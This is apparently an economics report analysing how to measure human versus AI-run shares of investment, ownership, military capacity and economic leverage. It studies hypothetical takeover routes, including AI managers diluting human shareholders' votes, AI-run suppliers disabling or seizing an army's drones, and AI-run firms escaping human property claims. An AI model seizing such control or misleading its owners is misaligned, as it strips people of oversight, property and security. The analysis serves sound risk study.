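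People who live off their capital could lose ownership share to firms that reinvest nearly everything. This isn't inevitable, since someone with ten thousand robots could live very well on the output of a hundred and use the rest to build more. The risk is greatest for people who start with little capital and have to consume most of what it produces.

### AI's share of American investment

No official statistic separates investment in AI from other investment, so estimates vary with what they include.

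| What the estimate includes | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment, all software, data centre construction | Third quarter of 2025 | One third of business investment |
| Data centres, computers, communications equipment | Late 2026 | 2.5% of GDP, or about 13% of private investment |
| The part of that spending above its 2015–2022 trend | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% of GDP, or about 7% of private investment |

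The first row comes from the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026), which reports that the share was the highest since 1947. This share is a very generous measure of AI because it includes office laptops and payroll software. The other two rows use figures from Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Private investment includes housing, which business investment leaves out.

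The last row assumes that ordinary spending on computers would have stayed on its earlier trend, and that all spending above that trend is due to AI. Epoch AI uses the same method for computers and notes that it can err in either direction. Some of the extra spending may have nothing to do with AI, but companies may also have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI ones.

Company accounts show who is spending the money. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, according to Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) in *Financing the AI Buildout*. Their investment should exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be the first time it exceeded what their operations bring in. These totals include spending on things other than AI. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at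 the end of 2025, according to Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff. Much of the rest was for warehouses and deliveries. The totals also miss some AI investment, because the companies increasingly lease data centres that others paid for.

The San Francisco Fed tried to link investment to AI more directly by comparing the number of positive and negative words in sentences about AI from public companies' earnings calls. Companies that were unusually positive about AI accounted for all the growth in public companies' capital spending since the start of 2024, while spending by the others fell slightly. Enthusiasm doesn't prove that AI was the reason for the spending, since a company that has just bought a lot of servers has an incentive to praise AI. But most of the growth came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which told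 investors that the money was going into data centres and computing equipment.

Furman calculates that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction spending fell by 22% for factories and 13% for offices, after adjusting for costs. AI investment is probably responsible for part of these declines, because strong demand for investment raises interest rates and makes other projects more expensive.

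### Imported chips and GDP growth

Investment in AI has added much less to American GDP than the amount spent. GDP measures production inside the country, so when a company imports a $30,000 chip, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract the same amount as an import.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, two thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for buildings, land and power. Furman assumes that the US imports about 90% of its computers but only 10% of what goes into construction. On those figures, roughly $26 billion goes abroad and $15 billion adds to US GDP. Furman's average import share for all the extra AI investment is higher than the campus's, at 75%, because equipment makes up more than two thirds of that investment.

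Soto and colleagues estimated AI's contribution to growth by adding investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their results for two quarters, in percentage points of annualised growth.

| | Before subtracting imports | Net imports | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
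| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The economy grew by 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, so AI investment accounted for about a third of growth after the correction and more than half without it. The Richmond Fed gives a far higher share for the first half of 2025, nearly 92% of GDP growth. Such figures depend heavily on how imports are treated.

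Even the corrected estimates are rough, because they include all business software and leave out communications equipment, some of which goes into data centres. Growth also varies from quarter to quarter as shipments of chips arrive. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and GDP at 3.4%. Statisticians later raised their estimates of both AI investment and AI imports. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that the contributions of the two were about equal in size and nearly cancelled out.

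Adding up contributions also can't show what would have happened without the data centres. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate this. Without the extra investment, interest rates would have been lower and people would have built more of other things. By this estimate, the boom had raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

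Correcting for imports matters for measuring American production, but much less for measuring control. A Taiwanese chip in a Virginia data centre adds nothing to US GDP when it arrives, but its American owner still decides what it computes.

### Investment compared with sales

AI's share of sales is far smaller than its share of investment. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that $164 billion of AI services were sold in 2025, about half a percent of US GDP. Even the narrowest investment estimate, 1.3% of GDP, is more than twice that. AI's share of final sales was smaller still, because many of the customers were businesses using AI to make something else. AI developers' revenue has grown extremely fast, but Carollo and colleagues describe it only as a "noticeable fraction" of the software industry's output.

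The gap exists because companies are building for customers they expect to have later. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment in US data centres will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country spent on building its railways or motorways. If those customers don't arrive, current investment will have been a poor guide to future output. The San Francisco Fed expects a few large companies would then bear most of the cost. In Furman's simulation, the end of the boom and the loss of the related stock market gains would cut GDP growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

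A sector's share of investment can also overstate its size if its capital wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. A sector with $1 trillion of chips that last five years has to invest $200 billion a year to stay the same size, while a sector with $1 trillion of school buildings that last fifty years needs only $20 billion. The chip sector would account for 91% of their combined investment, although neither sector was growing. Net investment, which subtracts the capital used up each year, is therefore a better early sign than total investment, but calculating it requires an estimate of how long AI chips remain useful, and nobody has much experience of that yet.

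With that correction, investment is the best early indicator of which sectors are gaining economic weight. It would have shown AI's growth well before sales did, and it can show whether schools and clinics are expanding or just charging more.

### Whose investment it is

None of this spending yet counts as investment by an AI-run sector, because people at companies such as Amazon and Meta decide on it. If AI systems took over those decisions, the AI-run share of investment could go from almost nothing to most of the total without any change in who owned the companies.

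| | AI-run sector's share of investment | Share of capital that people own |
|---|---|---|
| United States in 2026 | Close to 0% | Close to 100% |
| Pension funds own automated firms | 95% | 100% |
| A dozen founders own automated firms | 95% | 100% |
| AI systems own the firms they run | 95% | 10% |

The last three rows are imaginary cases with the same investment share, but people's position in each is very different. The ownership share also doesn't distinguish the pension funds from the founders, so it needs to be reported with a measure of how many people hold the capital.

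Ownership is already hard to trace. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how technology companies increasingly rent data centres from joint ventures or from companies set up to own a single project. An infrastructure fund might own the building while a private lender supplies most of the money, some of which belongs to people saving for retirement. The technology company decides what the chips are used for, the lender may be able to take over the building if the rent stops, and the savers bear part of the risk with almost no control.

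### The case for relying on ownership

Some people expect human influence to survive automation because people will still own the machines. The owners of an AI-run company would receive its profits, appoint its board and decide whether it built hospitals or casinos. They could replace an AI manager they disliked, much as shareholders replace a chief executive today.

Money might also become more powerful than it is now. A billionaire who wants to cure a disease currently has to identify outstanding scientists and persuade them to work on it, and many of the best would rather work on something else. Once AI systems can do the research, the billionaire can pay for as many copies of the best one as the available computers can run. But people who have only their work to offer would have much less chance of becoming rich.

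Ownership might preserve some people's influence while most others lose theirs. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps rising unless somebody stops it. They ask whether this claim, which most economists thought was wrong about the past, will become true once robots do the work. According to Forethought's summary, they conclude that the future will probably be extremely unequal, with inheritance mattering a great deal.

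Share prices have already moved in that direction. Furman reports that the value of seven companies central to the AI boom has more than tripled since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, while the rest of the US market rose by about half. Those seven account for about two fifths of the total increase. These figures imply that their share of the market grew from roughly a seventh to a quarter in four years. Anyone who held a fund that tracks the whole market kept pace with it automatically, unlike someone whose only asset was a house or a skill.

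### Aristocrats and industrialists

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has answered the ownership argument with the example of the landed aristocrats whom industrialists overtook. Before industrialisation, land was the main form of wealth in Europe, and aristocrats owned much of it. Many remained rich for generations, and some grew richer when a railway or a city reached their estates. But factories, mines and banks grew faster than farms, and political power gradually shifted to the people who held the new wealth. The aristocrats were in much the same position as the old owners with their 90 units.

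The example shows that a group can own most of an economy's capital at the start of a transformation and still not keep a large share. People as a whole may not lose out in the same way. The industrialists were a separate group from the aristocrats and owned their factories, whereas AI systems currently have no right to own property. If an AI-run company grows by 15% a year, its human shareholders' wealth grows with it. Aristocrats could share in the new growth by investing in railways instead of more land, and people could do the same by buying shares in AI-run companies.

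The comparison works only if most people lose ownership or control of the fast-growing capital. Governments might give AI systems the right to own property. The best companies might stay private, so ordinary savers can't buy shares in them. Or the owners might keep their shares but lose control. Suppose a family holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, and the company's AI managers issue 900 new shares to a fund run by other AI systems. If the fund pays a fair price, the family is no poorer, but its share of the votes falls from 10% to 1%.

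Shareholders would normally have to approve such a plan, but they would probably rely on AI systems to explain it and might have no independent way to check the advice. Owners already have trouble supervising human managers who know more than they do, and this knowledge gap could become much larger.

### What a property right rests on

A share or a title to land is usually an entry in a database that a company or a government maintains. The entry has value because courts will recognise it and police will enforce it if necessary. Economic models often assume this enforcement, so a model in which people own the robots for ever also assumes that some state remains able and willing to enforce their ownership.

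A government that no longer needed its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to protect their property. It could weaken their ownership without openly seizing anything, by taxing human shareholders heavily, limiting their voting rights or failing to act when somebody defrauded them.

Defenders of the ownership argument can reasonably reply that states have protected heirs and absentee landlords for centuries, even though many of them did nothing useful. Companies need secure property to trade and borrow, and AI-run companies would too. A government that confiscated one group's shares might frighten all other shareholders.

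That reply explains why property law would survive, but not why it would still cover everyone. Colonial governments enforced contracts among settlers while taking land from the people who already lived there. The settlers could see that the seizures were aimed at others, so they kept investing. Similarly, AI-run firms might trust a legal system that protected their contracts and ignored human claims.

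People who base their case on ownership would have to show that human owners can keep their share of the total as it grows, and that they can overrule an AI management on something important when it resists. They would also have to explain why a state that didn't need these owners would keep protecting them. Their critics have to explain who would end up with the capital and how. Pointing out that AI systems would run companies better than people do isn't enough, because the profits of a well-run company go to its shareholders unless something stops them.

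Neither side has proved its case yet, but the ownership argument is stronger for the early stages of automation than for the long run. At first, people would own nearly everything, staff the courts and still be able to change the law. Later, they would depend on institutions that needed them less and less, and the value of their ownership would depend entirely on how willing those institutions were to enforce it.

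## Share of military capacity

Courts and police can enforce property and other legal rights only if nobody can overpower them, so the safety of everything else people have depends partly on who commands the most force.

Military capacity is the ability to win a fight. It includes weapons, the people or machines that use them, and the fuel, repairs and information that keep them working.

### Why only relative capacity counts

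Ten times as much food makes a family better off whatever the neighbours are eating. Ten times as many weapons won't protect an army whose opponent now has a hundred times as many. Economists describe such situations with a contest success function:

p = m_h^k / (m_h^k + m_a^k)

Here m_h is the capacity of the human side, m_a is the capacity of the AI side, and p is the probability that the human side wins. The exponent k measures how decisive an advantage in capacity is. With k = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total capacity. With a higher k, the stronger side's chance of winning is greater than its share.

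Suppose the human side and the AI side each start with 10 weapons, then the human side builds up to 100 and the AI side to 900. The human side has ten times as many weapons as before, but with k = 1 its chance of winning has dropped from 50% to 10%.

| Human share of capacity | Chance of winning, k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 37% | 25% | 4% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
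| 1% | 9% | 1% | 0.0001% |

k is low in wars where terrain, surprise and luck decide many battles, and high where the larger force reliably destroys the smaller one. Nobody knows what k would be in a war between people and machines, so a 10% share could mean a serious chance of winning or almost none.

In another common formula, the odds of winning depend on the difference between the two sides' capacities instead of their ratio. A side with a constant 10% share then becomes less likely to win as both armies grow. If every ten units of advantage multiply a side's odds by about 2.7, a side with 1 unit against 9 wins 31% of the time, and a side with 10 against 90 wins 0.03% of the time. With either formula, getting richer protects people only if they keep up with the other side.

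### What arms races cost

Suppose two equal sides compete for a prize worth $100. Each buys weapons until another dollar of spending would raise its expected winnings by only a dollar. Under the contest function above, each side then spends $25 times k, as long as k is no more than 2. If k is 1, the two sides together spend half the value of the prize, and each still wins half the time. If weapons then become 90% cheaper, each side still spends $25 and gets ten times as many weapons, but neither is more likely to win.

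This is why military goods might keep their share of spending when machines make nearly everything cheap. In an essay for Forethought, Trammell explains how the share could even rise. In a war between small forces, chance sometimes lets the weaker side win. As forces grow, chance may matter less, until the side that spent more is almost certain to win. In the formula, k would increase with the size of the armies, and so would the fraction of the prize that each side was willing to spend. If machines made the weapons, military spending could eventually crowd out spending on human work such as live music, however much people enjoyed it.

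Military spending was $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world GDP, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). It had grown for eleven years in a row, and Russia, which was at war, spent 7.5% of its GDP. But 2.5% is a small share after more than a century in which industry made weapons far more powerful. Most states are not competing for everything their rivals own, and alliances and nuclear weapons discourage many of the wars they might otherwise prepare for. An endless rise in the military share is therefore a possibility that follows from Trammell's assumptions, but the historical record gives it little support.

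A small share of spending can still decide a contest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used 0.4% of US GDP.

### Which measures of size predict who wins

The nearest available test of these ideas comes from conflicts between states. Political scientists have long measured a state's power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages its share of six world totals:

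- population;
- urban population;
- iron and steel production;
- energy consumption;
- military spending;
- military personnel.

*The Balance of Power and War* explains that a score of 1 would mean that one country accounted for all six totals. The equal weights are arbitrary. The index counts city dwellers twice, gives steel the same weight in the age of microchips as in the age of battleships, and ignores the quality of weapons and training.

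The index's faults would be much worse in a comparison of people with machines. People would have 100% of the total population and the urban population. They would also have 100% of military personnel as long as one human soldier remained, because drones don't count as personnel. The human side would therefore score at least 0.5 even if AI systems had all the steel, energy and military spending.

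The index predicts conflict outcomes poorly, even for the states it was designed for. Researchers usually turn it into a capability ratio, which is one country's score divided by the sum of both countries' scores. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found this ratio "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which states threaten or use force against each other. They trained machine-learning models on the same underlying data, and the resulting score predicted outcomes about ten times as well.

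Because the data were the same, much of the ratio's failure must come from how it combines them. Averaging treats an extra share of steel as a perfect replacement for an equal share of troops, but an army might need some minimum of both. This is a reason to distrust any single average of human and AI resources, including averages of land, energy and chips. However, a tenfold improvement can still leave most outcomes unexplained if the starting point was close to zero.

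The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in 2018 that the main fault is counting gross resources. A populous, poor country has a large economy but uses most of it to feed, police and serve its own people, and can use only the remainder against others. Beckley approximates this remainder, or net resources, by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, China's GDP in 1870 was nearly twice Britain's, but Britain's income per person was six times China's. Beckley's measure therefore puts Britain ahead by about three to one, which fits the Chinese defeats of that period much better than GDP alone does. Beckley also found that net resources predicted the results of two centuries of wars and disputes involving great powers more accurately than gross resources did.

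Multiplying by income per person has no obvious meaning for an AI-run sector, which has no fixed number of members. Surplus domestic product, which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020, is easier to apply to such a sector. It is GDP minus the minimum cost of keeping the population alive.

| | Population | GDP | Cost of survival at $1,000 each | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 million | $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
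| Country B | 10 million | $150 billion | $10 billion | $140 billion |

Country A has the larger economy, but Country B could support the larger army. An AI-run sector would also have running costs, mainly electricity and replacement chips, but it would not need to feed people.

Both net measures subtract the cost of looking after people. A state that no longer needed its citizens as soldiers or taxpayers could strengthen its army by spending less on them. Hendrycks and Beckley both assume that states care about their power relative to rivals, and such states would be under pressure to make that cut.

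Other researchers count weapons directly. The political scientist J Andrés Gannon has assembled a dataset of the tanks, aircraft, ships and other equipment that countries own. These counts reflect fighting capacity better than steel or population does, but they omit how armies use the equipment. *Deficiency of Disparity*, which examines the Russo-Japanese War and the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine, finds that doctrine, readiness and the ability to move forces to the battlefield decided outcomes that broad indexes do not explain.

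Military spending also predicts victory only weakly. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years and found that a 12% rise in military spending was associated with a 0.52% higher probability of winning a conflict. In the contest function with k = 1, a side that starts level with its opponent and adds 12% to its capacity raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.8%. By the paper's estimate, its chance would rise to 50.5% at most. Taken literally, this implies a k below 0.2, and a side with a tenth of total spending would win about 40% of the time.

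That figure is probably far too low. Countries spend more when they expect a hard war, which hides some of the benefit of spending. Only about 30% of the conflicts in the data have a clear winner, and most conflicts are civil wars, where the weaker side can hide among the population. The link with casualties was stronger. A 12% rise in spending went with 3.4% fewer deaths on the spender's own side. Still, the low figure is a reason not to assume k is as high as 3.

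### What a military budget buys

Comparing military budgets requires a common set of prices, just as comparing output does. At market exchange rates, SIPRI puts 2025 military spending at $954 billion for the United States and $336 billion for China, or 35% as much. But Chinese soldiers earn much less than American soldiers, so a dollar of pay hires more of them.

Purchasing power parity (PPP) is an exchange rate that adjusts for such differences in prices. Ordinary PPP rates cover the whole economy, but an army buys an unusual mix of things. The economist Peter Robertson therefore built separate military rates for 59 countries, published in *The Real Military Balance* (2022). *Debating defence budgets* (Robertson, 2021) describes the method, which splits each budget into personnel, operations and equipment. It compares skill-adjusted wages for personnel, general prices for operations and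 equipment prices for equipment. It then averages the three price ratios, weighted by budget share.

Suppose a poorer country pays a quarter of American wages, half of American prices for operations and the full American price for equipment, and spends a third of its budget on each. The average price ratio is 0.58, so a budget of $90 billion at the market exchange rate is worth $154 billion in military purchasing power. Valuing each item separately at American prices would instead give $210 billion. The choice of prices matters here for the same reason as in measures of real output.

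In 2019 the combined military spending of China, India and Russia was $378 billion at market exchange rates, compared with $734 billion for the United States. At Robertson's military rates, the three together spent $840 billion. Some middle-income countries, including Ukraine, had real military budgets five or six times as large as their budgets at market rates.

*European countries catching up to US on military spend* (University of Western Australia, 2026) reports Robertson's latest estimate of China's 2025 spending, about $600 billion, or 64% of the American total. In the contest function with k = 3, a side with 35% of its opponent's capacity wins 4% of the time, and one with 64% wins 21% of the time. Spending is too poor a measure of capacity for these results to be forecasts of a real war, but they illustrate how a contest can magnify measurement errors.

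Other researchers get a much lower ratio with a similar method. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) estimates that China spent the equivalent of $471 billion in 2024, about twice its official budget but only 36% of comparable American spending. The US total in that comparison is about $1.3 trillion because it includes many costs that narrower definitions of defence leave out. The same Chinese figure would be about half of SIPRI's US total of $954 billion for 2025. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count as American defence. Robertson (2023), in *The Military Rise of China*, reports that earlier estimates of China's spending ranged from a quarter of the American level to near parity.

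Robertson warns that all these comparisons measure what goes into an army, not its power. The Afghan National Army had a large budget but collapsed in 2021.

The gap between a side's share of military spending and its share of the force could become far wider in an economy with AI-run production. In the two-sector example with σ = 0.5, a human-run unit costs as much as 10,000 AI-run units. Suppose the 50 human-run units are soldiers, the 5,000 AI-run units are drones, and a soldier fights as well as a drone. The human side then accounts for 99% of military spending and 1% of the force. It could buy drones instead, but only if the AI-run manufacturers were willing to sell them to it.

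### From states to sectors

Unlike a state, a sector usually doesn't hold territory, collect taxes or command an army. A human-run school and an AI-run factory in the same country pay for the same army, and they would be on the same side in a war with another country. Adding up the weapons that each sector owns or makes would therefore be little help in predicting who would fight whom.

Research on states shows that large populations and economies don't automatically become usable force, so people could not rely on their numbers or their 99% of spending. It is much less useful for judging the size of the danger, because every army in the data consisted mainly of people. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the basis of national power to shift from population and wealth towards AI chips, since enough AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce. If they are right, the historical relationship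 between a country's people and its strength will not hold in the case considered here.

A conflict between a government with an AI-run army and its own citizens is more likely than one between sectors. Civil wars provide some evidence about such conflicts. Benmelech and Monteiro found that a 12% rise in military spending went with a 2.2% lower long-run probability of civil conflict, relative to the average. In countries with little ethnic polarisation, where rebellion was less likely anyway, spending had no discernible effect. An army that deters warlords can also deter people from resisting a government that has taken away their rights. With an AI-run army, the government would also not face soldiers refusing orders, unless its systems were built to refuse.

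A human-run army may not control all of its capacity. Suppose it has 100 units and faces an AI-run army that also has 100. Twenty of the human-run army's units work independently, and the other 80 are drones that depend on software from an AI-run supplier.

| What the supplier does | Human capacity | AI capacity | Human chance, k = 1 | Human chance, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the software running | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
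| Turns it off | 20 | 100 | 17% | 0.8% |
| Takes over the drones | 20 | 180 | 10% | 0.1% |

A count of equipment would show the human army with 100 units in every row. Human officers would also seem to be in charge during peacetime, because the supplier would have no reason to interfere. Measuring people's real capacity would require finding out which weapons would still work if the supplier cut them off, and who could change their software.

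An army could insist on weapons that work without outside help, or require an officer to approve every strike, but either precaution might make it weaker. If an opponent's drones choose a target in a second and the officer takes a minute, the army may lose its own drones while it waits. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength, and they list human control over AI-assisted command among the problems that technical fixes alone won't solve. Because military power is relative, the army that gives up the most human control without losing reliability gains an advantage, so the human-run share of capacity could fall even if every government would prefer to keep people in command.

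### Deterrence and ordinary politics

The weaker side can be safe even if it is unlikely to win a war. Suppose an AI-run side would have a 90% chance of winning and would gain 100 units from victory, for an expected gain of 90. If people could destroy 95 units' worth of its data centres and power lines during the war, it would do better not to attack. The absolute damage people can inflict protects them in this case, which is an exception to the rule that only relative capacity counts. Small nuclear arsenals protect states from much stronger ones in the same way.

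Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that rival states can deter one another from a dangerous bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects involved, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It depends on data centres being hard to defend, and on people commanding the weapons that would attack them. They also list ways advanced AI could undermine deterrence, such as sensors that reveal hidden submarines and defences that stop a retaliatory missile strike. People could therefore lose their protection because of an opponent's new invention, even if their own arsenal stayed the same.

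The historical evidence that military spending deters conflict is positive but modest. In Benmelech and Monteiro's data, a 12% rise in spending went with a 2% lower likelihood of conflict ten years later, relative to the average. The likelihood fell by 3.6% in democracies but rose by 0.8% in autocracies, perhaps because some autocracies were preparing to attack.

Military capacity is a useful measure of whether people could defend their rights and property if every other protection failed, but a poor measure of their influence in ordinary politics. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and its citizens still choose their governments and win cases in court. In a stable democracy, the generals command nearly all the country's weapons but have less say over schools than the teachers' unions do. Unarmed citizens can still direct such a government because the army obeys it and it accepts election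 results, so for everyday purposes, whose orders the armed forces follow matters far more than how their equipment is divided.

Force becomes important when someone powerful ignores a verdict or an election result. Armies take years to build, and an army that depends on AI-run suppliers might take just as long to end that dependence. People would therefore need to keep reliable command of enough force to deter such defiance well before anyone seemed likely to attempt it.

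## Influence that comes from being hard to replace

An AI-run supplier that can switch off an army's drones has power over that army even if its fee is a thousandth of the defence budget. The power comes from dependence, meaning how much another actor would lose if a sector withdrew its output and the actor switched to the best substitutes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people because states need them, which implies that influence follows dependence. If they are right, a sector's size matters only as far as it indicates how much others would lose.

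### What a share of sales predicts

For small changes, size is a good indicator. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in an efficient economy,

% change in total output = (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × % change in the producer's productivity

If a producer's sales equal 4% of GDP and its productivity falls by 1%, total output falls by 0.04%. The formula uses sales rather than value added, so BEA's kayak maker would count for $100,000 instead of $40,000. In the two-sector example, both sectors sell only to final buyers, so a sector's sales share equals its nominal share.

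The theorem works because a competitive price equals the value buyers place on one more unit. Any share of spending is therefore a poor guide to the harm of losing many units.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares Walmart with US electricity production. Each has sales of roughly 4% of GDP, so by Hulten's theorem they are equally important, but a large fall in electricity production would do much more damage than a similar fall at Walmart. As electricity gets scarcer, its price rises so steeply that its share of spending grows, and each further percent lost reduces GDP by more than the one before.

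Baqaee and Farhi correct for this by adding a term for the change in the share. In an economy like the two-sector example, where workers and machines cannot move between sectors, their formula becomes

ln(Y₁/Y₀) ≈ s × ln(a) + ½ × s × (1 − s) × (1 − 1/σ) × (ln a)²

Y₀ and Y₁ are total output before and after the withdrawal, s is the sector's share of spending beforehand, and a is the fraction of its output that remains. The first term is Hulten's theorem in logarithms. The second term is negative when σ is below 1, which makes the loss larger. It is zero when σ is 1, and partly offsets the first term when σ is above 1.

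### Withdrawing each sector in the example

With σ = 0.5, the human-run sector has 99% of spending in the later year and the AI-run sector has 1%. The table shows how much total output, measured by buyers' satisfaction, falls when either sector withdraws part of its production.

| Part of its output withdrawn | Loss if the human-run sector does it | Loss if the AI-run sector does it |
|---|---|---|
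| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first two rows, a sector's share of spending is a reasonable guide to the damage it could do. By the last row it is useless, because the sector with 1% of spending is as indispensable as the one with 99%. People in this economy could halt it by refusing to work, but so could whoever controls the machines.

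Baqaee and Farhi's correction helps with moderately large withdrawals. If the AI-run sector halves its output, Hulten's theorem in logarithms gives a loss of 0.7%, the corrected formula gives 0.9%, and the true loss is 1.0%. If it withdraws 99%, the three figures are 4%, 14% and 50%. Even the corrected formula is therefore far off for a threat to stop work altogether, which is the most important case for human influence. Estimating that loss would require knowing how well buyers could manage with almost none of the sector's output, which nobody can observe while the sector is still working.

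With σ = 2, the human-run sector has 9% of spending, and losing all of it would leave buyers 17% worse off. The loss is almost twice the share because buyers lose the hours of human work they valued most as well as those they nearly did without. Losing the AI-run sector would leave them 99% worse off. Whether a general strike would be a catastrophe or a large inconvenience therefore depends on σ.

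### Why electricity matters more than shops

Baqaee and Farhi's model helps explain which sectors can do more damage than their size suggests. If only some industries use a product, customers can switch to goods made without it. Nearly every industry uses energy, so switching helps little. In their simulation of US industry, a large fall in oil and gas productivity reduced total output much more than the same fall in retail, although the two have similar sales. The oil and gas fall also did more damage than the same fall in any larger industry. The simulation leaves out government, so it gives no estimate for courts or public schools.

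Losses also depend on whether other workers can fill the gap. When workers can move freely to where they are needed, a shortage in one sector reduces total output much less, even if buyers can hardly substitute one good for another. For example, striking teachers would have less leverage in a country with many unemployed graduates who could teach.

Baqaee and Farhi applied their method to the oil crises of the 1970s. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, while production fell by about 13% relative to its trend. Multiplying the fall by the original share gives a loss of 0.23% of world output. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives 0.61%, almost three times as much. The share a sector would have during a shortage is therefore better evidence of how much the economy depends on it than its share in normal times.

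### Germany without Russian gas

Germany's more recent loss of Russian gas provides a rare test of such predictions. Russia supplied about half of Germany's gas imports before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. German politicians and business leaders warned that losing this gas would be ruinous, and one study paid for by a lobby group predicted that GDP would fall by almost 13%.

In March 2022 a group of economists that included Baqaee predicted that Germany would lose between 0.5% and 3% of GDP in the first year. *What if* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation. Gas imports were worth about 1% of GDP, and the group assumed that Germany would have 30% less gas. Hulten's theorem implies a loss of about 0.3% of GDP. The group's simplest model, with a σ of only 0.1 between gas and everything else, gave a loss of 2.2%, about seven times as much.

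Russia almost completely stopped pipeline gas deliveries to Germany in late summer 2022. Over the following four quarters, German GDP was 1.9% lower than the main German research institutes had forecast that spring, and the gap reached 3% by the end. Other bad news may have caused part of the gap, so Bachmann and colleagues regard it as an upper limit on the effect of the cutoff. Companies switched fuels, found new suppliers and imported products that take a lot of energy to make.

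Geerolf (2023) argues in *The "Baqaee-Farhi Approach" and a Russian Gas Embargo* that the method is strongly biased towards small losses. The test was also milder than the scenario, since gas consumption fell by about 20% rather than 30%. But the result is hard to reconcile with a 13% collapse, and it is good evidence that an economy can replace a vital input faster than its users expect.

The loss was also very uneven. Hassan (2023) suggests in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that the cut-off may have been a major shock for the chemical company BASF but not for the economy as a whole. BASF's chief executive had been among those warning of economic destruction.

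After months of such warnings, Germany had decided against imposing its own ban on Russian gas. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, call the failure to impose sanctions sooner a major missed opportunity. Exaggerated fears of dependence can evidently give a supplier influence too, at least until someone tests them. People could likewise keep some influence over an AI-run economy as long as its managers overestimated the harm of doing without people.

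### Whether energy's small cost hides its importance

Some researchers think prices understate the importance of energy even for small changes. In *How energy conversion drives economic growth*, Kümmel and Lindenberger (2014) estimated output elasticities for Germany, Japan and the United States in the second half of the 20th century. An input's output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1% and the others stay the same. In standard theory, it equals the input's share of total costs.

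| | Share of total costs | Estimated output elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | About 5% | 0.35 to 0.73 |
| Labour | About 70% | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Capital | About 25% | 0.18 to 0.51 |

On these estimates, 10% more energy would raise output by 3.5% to 7.3%, and 10% more labour would raise it by about 1%. Ayres, van den Bergh and colleagues (2013) also conclude, in *The underestimated contribution of energy to economic growth*, that energy matters much more than its cost share suggests.

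The standard theory assumes that firms keep buying an input until one more unit is worth only its price. Kümmel and Lindenberger reply that technology stops firms before that point. A machine running at full capacity can't use more energy, and firms can automate only so far at any given time. They also point to the energy crisis of 1973–75, when industrial countries cut their energy use by up to 7%. Since energy made up 5% of costs, the standard theory implies that output should have fallen by 0.35%, but it fell by up to about ten times as much.

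Neither side's estimates are reliable. Couix (2019), in *L'énergie et les fonctions de production agrégées*, reviews four decades of this research and finds that the standard method's results largely follow from its assumption that prices equal what each input contributes. Kümmel and Lindenberger avoid that assumption by fitting their equations directly to output data, but Couix finds statistical problems at least as serious in their approach and suspects that some of the results are mathematical artefacts. The estimates for labour are particularly weak. For example, the American estimate is 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.14.

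Baqaee and Farhi offer a less radical explanation, in which energy's cost share correctly predicts the effect of a small change but a large shortage does disproportionate harm. This fits the difference between electricity and Walmart without assuming that firms misjudge the value of energy every day. It doesn't fully explain the 1970s recessions, since the loss they estimate, 0.61% of world output, is well below the falls that Kümmel and Lindenberger cite. But Baqaee and Farhi leave out changes in employment and investment, which would have made their estimate larger.

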